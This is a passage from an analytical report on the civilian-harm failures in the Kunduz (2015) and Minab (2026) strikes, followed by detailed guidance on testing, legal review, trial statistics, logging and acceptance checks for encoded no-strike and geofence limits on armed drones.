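On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran it, counted 42 dead. MSF had given American forces the hospital's coordinates, most recently a few days before the attack, and the site was on the no-strike list. US Central Command released a redacted investigation report in April 2016.

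The crew had taken off early to respond to an emergency, without the usual briefing or the no-strike data. Headquarters could have sent the data during the flight, but the aircraft's data link failed. Afghan forces had asked for a strike on an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had occupied. The crew moved away after what they took to be a missile launch, and from the new position the coordinates led their sensors to an empty field. They searched nearby for a building that fitted the description and settled on the hospital.

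About a minute before firing, the crew sent the building's coordinates to their headquarters, which did have the no-strike list. Nobody there matched the coordinates to the list. According to the American account, the attack lasted about half an hour, and MSF staff telephoned American officers while it was happening. MSF said it lasted around an hour.

Software at headquarters could have compared one pair of coordinates with the whole list in a fraction of a second. Of the six cases, this is the clearest example of an attack that enforcing the force's own data would have prevented, provided headquarters could have blocked the guns or ordered the crew to stop in time. An onboard program that searched an empty list would have found no match and permitted the strike, whereas one that locked the weapons until it had a complete list for the area would have kept the gunship from firing.

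With that lock, however, a gunship without its list would have arrived unable to shoot, and this crew had taken off in a hurry to help troops in danger. Loading a standing copy of the list every day, before any alarm, would avoid most of these failures and let the crew launch quickly with data no more than a day old.

An approval record with a tight distance limit, like the battalion's 50 m allowance, would also have helped. The Kunduz crew chose a building hundreds of metres from the coordinates they had received, so software that compared the aimpoint with the approved point would have blocked the attack even without a list of hospitals. The crew would then have had to ask why the coordinates led to a field.

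### Minab, 2026: a school recorded as a naval facility

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that two missiles hit the school, both Tomahawks. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* reports at least three.

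A Tomahawk cruise missile flies without a crew, so this case is the closest of the six to one involving an uncrewed vehicle. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison is limited because people chose the target and approved it before launch. But neither a cruise missile nor a drone that has lost its link has a pilot who might notice a playground.

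Reported death tolls differ, and in March Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) noted that the US government had not confirmed one. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cites figures from Iranian state media. A letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) gives another total and says that, if the reports are true, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

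| Who gives the figure | Dead in total | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in CNN | 182 (168 + 14 adults) | 168 |
| Tehran Times | 168 | Not stated separately |
| Minab's prosecutor, in Tehran Times | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International, in Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Senators' letter of 13 July, in the U.S. Senate | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

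The number 168 appears as the count of children in one row and as the total number of dead in another. Someone may have confused the two, which would explain much of the gap between the highest figure and the rest.

### What officials have said about Minab

The American government has said little on the record. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general from outside CENTCOM would lead an investigation that would take "as long as necessary". According to Fox News, CENTCOM declined to confirm whether an American missile had hit the school. In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that he was committed to transparency.

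President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain who was responsible, and then that he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. He also claimed that Iran had Tomahawks, but munitions experts told Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore that Iran does not have them (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). On 14 July, Trump said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

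In September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran publicly concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman responded by dismissing the UN Human Rights Council and calling Iran the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes.

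None of these statements explains how the school became a target. Journalists got the explanations from anonymous sources, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Later reports agree, but this remains unconfirmed.

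### Old records and an analyst's note

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the naval base in one compound. A fence and a separate entrance had appeared by 2016, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, which relays a July CNN report. Bloomberg dates the finished walls to 2017 and describes a 2018 image with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In December 2025, dozens of people appeared to be playing in the yard.

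The official target database still classified the school building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool, but that tool was not connected to the database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, people reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) objected that the school had been on lists of "verified targets".

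The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and would have shown the fence, and a good-quality image could have shown the playground markings too. The age of the imagery would then be only part of the explanation, because nobody had connected the evidence already visible in it with the target record.

A newer image was probably available. A photograph from any day in December 2025 would have been at most 89 days old on the day of the strike, within the 90-day guideline of 2015. It is not publicly known whether the guideline still applied in 2026 or whether planners had the December image.

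The school's origin may have made the error easier to believe. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard sailors, and argued that Iran used civilians there as shields. Even if the school did serve sailors' children, they are civilians, and their parents' military service does not make their school a military objective.

### The warnings and the role of Maven

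According to CNN's sources, the platform that staff used to develop targets warned them, as designed, when intelligence was years old and needed checking. Antena 3 explains that a flagged target could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Commanders gave that approval for the sake of speed, and two sources said that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. One source told CNN that the intelligence was "obviously old info" (quoted in Aydogan, 2026).

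This was therefore a block that a person could lift, the third of the four strengths of enforcement described at the start. The people who lifted it had the authority to do so, but they approved many targets in a short time, when much of the data was more than ten years old, so they had little chance to consider each one on its merits.

Bloomberg's sources gave a somewhat different account, saying that some CENTCOM personnel relied too heavily on Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and manage targets. According to the sources, these staff expected Maven to point out old or inconsistent intelligence. In the Los Angeles Times version, it is unclear why they believed this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

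The two accounts conflict if the same people saw the alerts and also took the lack of a warning from the software to mean there was no problem. Both can be true if the alerts appeared in a different program, or if they reached commanders but not the staff using Maven. In CNN's version, people overruled a warning, while in Bloomberg's they trusted a check that the software may never have performed. The difference matters to designers because a block that nobody could lift would fix only the first problem.

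Speed made both problems worse. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The Decoder reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model that ran inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not show that it suggested the school.

Human checks had also been reduced. The Pentagon had cut its civilian harm teams by about 90%, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. According to Bloomberg, it is unclear whether reviewers would have raised questions about the school. Another optional step, called target vetting, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is not publicly known whether CENTCOM used it.

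### Would a hard limit have protected the school?

An onboard no-strike check would almost certainly not have stopped the missiles, because staff draft the no-strike list from the database's category codes, and the database listed this building as a naval facility. A larger margin would not have helped, since the school had no outline to expand. An engagement area drawn around the compound as it stood in 2013 would have included the school and allowed attacks on it.

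The age alert is more promising. If lifting it had required a new review, the target would have stayed off the list until an analyst looked at the site again. A recent image alone would probably have raised doubts, given the people in the yard.

The objection to such a block is that it could have delayed much of the first day's attack. The real figures are not public, but if 400 of 1,000 targets were fixed sites with expired records, and an analyst needed 30 minutes to compare each one with a recent image, the work would take 200 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 20 analysts. CENTCOM might not have had 20 analysts to spare, because staff were first updating records of missile sites and aircraft, which posed a more immediate threat to American forces.

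Buildings do not move, however, so a commander can strike a naval office a day later if its records are not ready. The delay sacrifices some surprise, and people and equipment may leave the building in the meantime. It seems justified when someone last checked the building ten years ago, because it is then uncertain whether civilians are inside and doubtful that the strike will hit anything of military value.

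People under pressure may try to get around a strict block. Analysts could renew the date on each record without studying the image, which would clear the alert. A commander could also raise the age limit from one year to twelve. The software should therefore require each renewal to include the date of the image, the name of the person who examined it and a short description of the building's current use. A second person should approve any change to the age limit.

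If the unconnected tool had created a provisional no-strike entry from the analyst's note in 2019, the school would have been protected for more than six years before the strike, even if nobody had verified the note. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already allow unverified entries for sites at risk. Some notes would be wrong and would temporarily protect real military sites, but commanders could request a review of any entry that blocked an operation.

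After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Software used this way can add protection without removing any, but staff who expect Maven to catch mistakes may check less carefully themselves. Investigators reportedly found that staff had the same habit before the strike.

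### The unreleased inquiry

The Pentagon had not published its report by late November 2026. Two early damage reviews had pointed to the United States within a week of the strike, and investigators sent their findings to CENTCOM in April. CNN reported that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third review, a thorough study of all the intelligence. An American official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace it, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. But one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

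CENTCOM also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned in interviews. CNN's sources objected that commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used this information to avoid further mistakes. Their objection applies to software too, because engineers cannot correct a fault in a database or an approval process that nobody has told them about.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried the story and a Pentagon official's reply that the investigation was continuing and there were "no updates". A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has similar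 language. On 22 November, the Russian news site 72news.ru, summarising an article in The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike were still undisclosed.

The details above could therefore change. For example, if the report shows that the alerts never reached the officers who approved the school as a target, the case would count as missing data rather than a bypassed warning.

### The faults compared

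Data is *wrong* when an entry contradicts the situation on the ground, and *missing* when the right entry exists somewhere but not where someone needs it. People *misread* a measure when they apply it incorrectly or assume something that is not in it. They *bypass* a warning when they receive it but go ahead anyway. Most of these attacks involved more than one fault, so some appear twice in the table.

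| Fault | Cases | What a hard limit would do | What else the force needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Belgrade: the embassy's old address. Minab: a school recorded as a naval facility | Enforce the error faithfully | Regular checks of each site's location and use against outside sources |
| Missing data | Tarnak Farm: no entry for the range. Kunduz: no no-strike list on board | Permit the strike, unless the software locks the weapons when data is incomplete | A check before take-off that the list is complete and current; a second check at headquarters |
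| Misread measure | Northern Iraq: different instructions about a code. Nasiriyah: a clearance based on a false belief about the front | Fix it if the software can test the rule, such as the need for a commander's approval; otherwise enforce the mistake | Comparison of orders between units; reported positions of friendly troops |
| Bypassed warning | Tarnak Farm: an instruction to hold fire. Minab: alerts about old intelligence, according to press reports | Fix it, if nobody can lift the block without a new check or approval | Enough analysts to carry out the checks in time |

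## Testing and approving the encoded limits

Before a force uses an armed drone with encoded limits, someone has to decide whether the software enforces those limits and whether they match the commander's orders and the situation on the ground. In Belgrade and Minab the data was wrong, so even many flawless test flights would not have revealed the fault.

### What American policy requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires tests, training and doctrine together to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The directive gives no figures for the area, the time or an acceptable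 breach rate, so each programme must set its own.

The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys, lost communications and human error, so a manufacturer can't excuse a breach of the limits by blaming the enemy. Reviewers can still reject a monitor that locks the weapons at the slightest uncertainty, because minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target.

The drone in the example counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selects each target. It needs testing and a legal review but no approval from the Pentagon's leadership. A loitering munition that searches for any rocket launcher counts as autonomous. Unless it falls under an exception, mostly for defensive systems, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The example drone would need the same approvals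 if its designers added a mode that let it choose its own targets after losing the link, even if operators rarely used that mode. The directive does not cover unarmed drones, although one that strays into corridor H7 can still hit a helicopter.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate testing section, so the testing requirements appear to still apply. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any such waiver within 30 days and give the system, the reason and the duration.

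The directive may soon change. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year. By late November the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update, though it may have issued one without making it public.

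*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopts this view when it updates its autonomous weapons directive, some ground-station software may need the same tests as the drone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. Until the Pentagon settles the matter, an acceptance report should state which version of the directive the testers used.

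### Legal review and the treaty talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the directive requires legal reviews when the military acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

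Lawyers reviewing a weapon may find it lawful only if it stays inside a small area for a short time. They then need the test results for both limits, including the highest breach rate that the tests could not rule out. Their approval covers the weapon and its intended use but not any particular attack, so the duty to verify each target remains.

States are also discussing new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The measures the ICRC wants include limits on area, duration and target type. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that, before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding.

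The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions need consensus, so a single country can block them. For now, no dedicated treaty sets limits that testers could check, though existing humanitarian law still applies.

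### The tests, in order

The first test *compares the encoded measures with the signed order*. The tester should read the data back from the drone, because the ground station's file may differ from what the drone loaded. Someone who did not encode the measures then checks the number of entries and every shape, height, time, rule and exception. Suppose a clerk types 3,120 instead of 3,210 and moves the north-east corner of the battalion's 2 by 2 km no-fire area 90 m south. The mistake leaves a triangle of 90,000 square metres unprotected, 15 times the size of the clinic compound, but the no-fire area shrinks by only 2.25% and looks normal on a screen.

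The test fails if the drone's limits differ from the order without explanation, even if the outline is correct and only an exception is missing. Comparing the drone's data with the database it came from isn't enough, because a clerk's mistake would appear in both. The tester can also check the limits against known friendly positions, such as a patrol's base.

Next, the tester deliberately loads faulty geometry, such as the unclosed outlines and swapped coordinates described earlier, or a square whose corners are listed in the wrong order. The boundary of that square crosses itself like a bow tie and encloses only half the intended area. The software fails the test if it drops or repairs a faulty shape without reporting it, because the operator will believe that the intended limit is in force. It should reject the update, keep the previous version and report the error. If it has no valid version,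 it should keep the weapons locked.

*Simulation* then lets the team fly thousands of approaches with different winds, speeds and position errors. Random runs seldom produce the worst combination, so the team should also use a search program that starts from the runs with the narrowest margins and makes their conditions harder. The tests should include authorised crossings and permitted strikes, and count blocking them as a failure along with any breach. Otherwise, a monitor that blocked everything would pass. The simulator also needs its own code to decide whether the drone crossed a boundary. If it uses the drone's code, a mistake in that code will also hide the breach from the testers.

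Simulation can miss faults in timing, so the next step is to *run the drone's own computers on a bench with simulated sensor signals*. Vagal and colleagues' geofence check, for example, took 45 times as long on a cheap drone as in their simulator. A restart can be even more serious. If the monitor briefly loses power and takes 20 seconds to reload its limits, a drone flying at 40 m/s covers 800 m in that time, almost twice the distance it needs to turn away from H7 in still air. The drone fails the test if it flies on towards the boundary without a working monitor, or if the restart closes the weapon circuit. The tester should measure the signal at the weapon's connector, with a dummy load attached, because a screen that shows "blocked" does not prove that the circuit is open.

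The team can then fly the drone without weapons. It should carry inert loads with the same weight and shape as the weapons, and the test boundaries should lie over empty ground, well inside the real limits of the range. If the drone takes 3 seconds to roll into a turn instead of the expected 2, it needs 40 m more to turn in still air. The test has then failed, even if the wind kept the drone from crossing the test boundary, because the team calculated the margins from a wrong model. A drone that carries a weapon under each wing should also repeat the turns with only one load, since it will fly home that way after a single release.

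The last step is to cut the links and corrupt the position data, first on the bench and then in unarmed flight. Transmitting false satellite signals can endanger other aircraft, so it is safer to alter the data inside the drone while a safety pilot uses a separate position source. The team should test both a slow drift and a sudden jump in the reported position, and break the link halfway through an update. The drone fails the test if it sends a release signal when its position is too uncertain, or if an expired permission becomes valid again when the link returns. It also fails if it reports that it holds version 8 after loading only half of the entries.

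### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof covers every possible input, as long as its assumptions hold, whereas tests can cover only some. NASA's Langley centre publishes PolyCARP, a library of polygon algorithms for uses such as geofencing. NASA researchers proved its core algorithms correct in PVS, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Such a proof for the algorithm that decides whether a point is inside an outline establishes that the answer is correct for every point and every valid outline.

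A common assumption is that arithmetic is exact, but computers round their numbers. A small rounding error can make a program take the wrong branch and give a wrong answer, even for a point far from the boundary. In 2019, researchers from NASA and elsewhere published a version of the algorithm with a proof that accounts for rounding. The person approving the drone should therefore ask which theorem the developers proved and whether it applies to the onboard code or only to the algorithm on paper.

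The polygon proof also leaves out the position sensor, the aircraft's turning ability and the wind. A developer can prove more by adding a model of the aircraft, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees based on a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. They also distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from *validation*, which checks whether it meets the user's needs.

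The most important omission is a check that the polygon is correct, which requires comparing it with the order, a survey or a recent image.

### What trial numbers prove

Let p be the probability that a trial ends in a breach. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no breach in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean series only 5% of the time:

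(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a breach, the true breach rate could still be about 1%, and after 3,000 it could be about 0.1%. If there is one breach in 300 trials, the rate could be about 1.6%. If the team then changes the software to fix the cause, it should start the count again, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

A 1% breach rate is high for a system in regular use. If drones approach their boundaries 200 times in a month, the chance of at least one breach is 87%. Hobbs and colleagues cite a civil aviation standard that treats a failure as "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through flight testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. A force therefore has to combine trials with proofs, engineering analysis and separate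 safeguards.

Trials are also seldom independent. Suppose a team counts 300 approaches but makes them on 30 flights, ten at a time, with the same wind, software settings and sensor calibration on each flight. If all ten approaches on a flight always succeed or fail together, the team really has 30 trials, and the breach rate could be as high as 9.5%. For partial dependence, a common estimate of the effective number of trials is

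effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of approaches per flight and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ at 0.2, the 300 approaches are worth about 107 independent ones, and the limit is 2.8%. Simulations can be worse in this respect. If the program and its inputs are identical each time, running it 3,000 times is one trial.

Trials also don't usually match wartime conditions. If only 20 of the 300 trials took place under jamming, those 20 cannot rule out a breach rate of about 14% under jamming, whatever the overall average. An enemy will also look for the conditions in which the drone fails and create them as often as possible. The directive requires realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, so a separate team should try to cause breaches, and the test report should give results for each condition.

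Trials of the drone don't show how often staff encode a control measure wrongly, so this needs a separate check. If an auditor compares 300 past entries with their orders and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a mission extract of 32 no-strike entries would have a 28% chance of containing at least one mistake. With so few entries, checking all 32 before the flight is better than relying on the audit.

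### Records for an investigator

After a breach or a mistaken strike, an investigator has to establish what information the drone had and what people instructed it to do. The table lists the minimum an investigator needs to do this.

| Record | What it lets the investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Version and fingerprint of the limits in force, with loading time | Whether the drone had the current order |
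| Position, source and estimated error | Whether the drone could have been inside a closed area |
| Every blocked action, with the limit that blocked it | Whether the planner or operator kept trying to break a limit |
| Every permitted release, with all check results | Which check should have stopped a mistaken strike |
| Every override or correction, with the person, time, reason and evidence | Who changed the limit and what they had looked at |
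| Link status, messages and acknowledgements | Whether a late change reached the drone |
| Software version and weapon settings | Whether the drone matched the one that passed the tests |

The position record has to include the estimated error. If a log places the drone 100 m outside H7 but the error was 300 m, the drone may have been among the helicopters. The log should also keep the coordinates that the weapon received.

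Ten records a second at 200 bytes each take up about 144 MB on a 20-hour flight, so nothing needs to be left out to save space. The drone should keep the log in protected memory and, while the link works, send the main events to the ground station in case the drone crashes or the enemy captures it. Because the log contains outlines and approvals, it needs the same encryption as the lists. The ground station should keep its own log of what the operator saw and said, because a log on the aircraft would not contain conversations like those in the withheld recordings from the World Central Kitchen case.

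The team can test the logs before they are needed by giving only the logs to someone who did not attend a trial and asking that person to work out what happened, including why the monitor intervened. If the person can't, the logs are inadequate.

### Changes after approval

An approval applies to one configuration of the drone, and later changes can invalidate it. Under the directive, testers must check that changes made after the initial operational tests have not degraded critical safety features. They may also have to test each new *operating state*, a description of the system's status at a given moment. Changes to how the system moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

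If engineers briefly allow the drone to finish an attack after losing its link, testers need to check how it enters and leaves this new state, in which it can fire without contact. A heavier weapon requires new test flights because it changes the effects footprint and the turn. A new no-fire area of a type the team has already tested needs only the comparison with the order and the geometry check, because requiring a flight test would leave the patrols without protection for days.

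Reviewers are under pressure to move quickly, so it is important to settle such cases in advance. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo that bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the necessary information. The memo applies only to counter-drone systems, but if the Pentagon extended the rule to attack drones, whether a changed limit got a new safety review would depend largely on what counts as a material change. A new exception to a no-fire area may take only one line of code, but it can permit strikes that the software used to block.

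Developers increasingly use AI to write such changes. Under Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September, AI-generated code counts as unverified input, and a person has to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules also cover automated tests. This is sensible, because a model that gets a no-fire area wrong in the code may repeat the error in the test. Someone who knows the doctrine should therefore write the tests' expected results.

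The force also has to monitor the drone in service, which may be the weakest part of current practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October GAO audit that surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. An approving officer can avoid this uncertainty about monitoring by requiring the name of the person responsible for it.

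### Acceptance checklist

The approving officer should not depend on the manufacturer or the programme office for the evidence. An officer who refuses to approve the weapons can still allow the drone to fly unarmed reconnaissance if its movement limits have passed testing.

| Check | Refuse if |
|---|---|
| The limits on board match the signed orders | Anyone finds an unexplained difference, or only the person who encoded the limits has checked them |
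| Protected sites match current outside evidence | The reviewers cannot give the date and source of the last check of a site's location and use |
| The software handles bad data safely | It silently changes, drops or partly loads a limit |
| The monitor works on the real hardware | A restart or the loss of the planner can leave the weapons unlocked |
| The drone stays within its limits in flight | It breaches a limit, or uses more room than the model predicts and nobody has corrected the margins |
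| The drone responds safely to lost links and false positions | It can fire on an expired permission or with excessive position error |
| The trial figures support the claimed breach rate | The team counts dependent trials as independent, or leaves out jamming and bad weather |
| Legal review covers the drone as built | The lawyers assumed a limit that the tests did not confirm |
| The logs let an outsider reconstruct a trial | They omit the limit version, the position error, or who made an override |
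| A named person is responsible for monitoring and retesting | Nobody has defined which changes end the approval |
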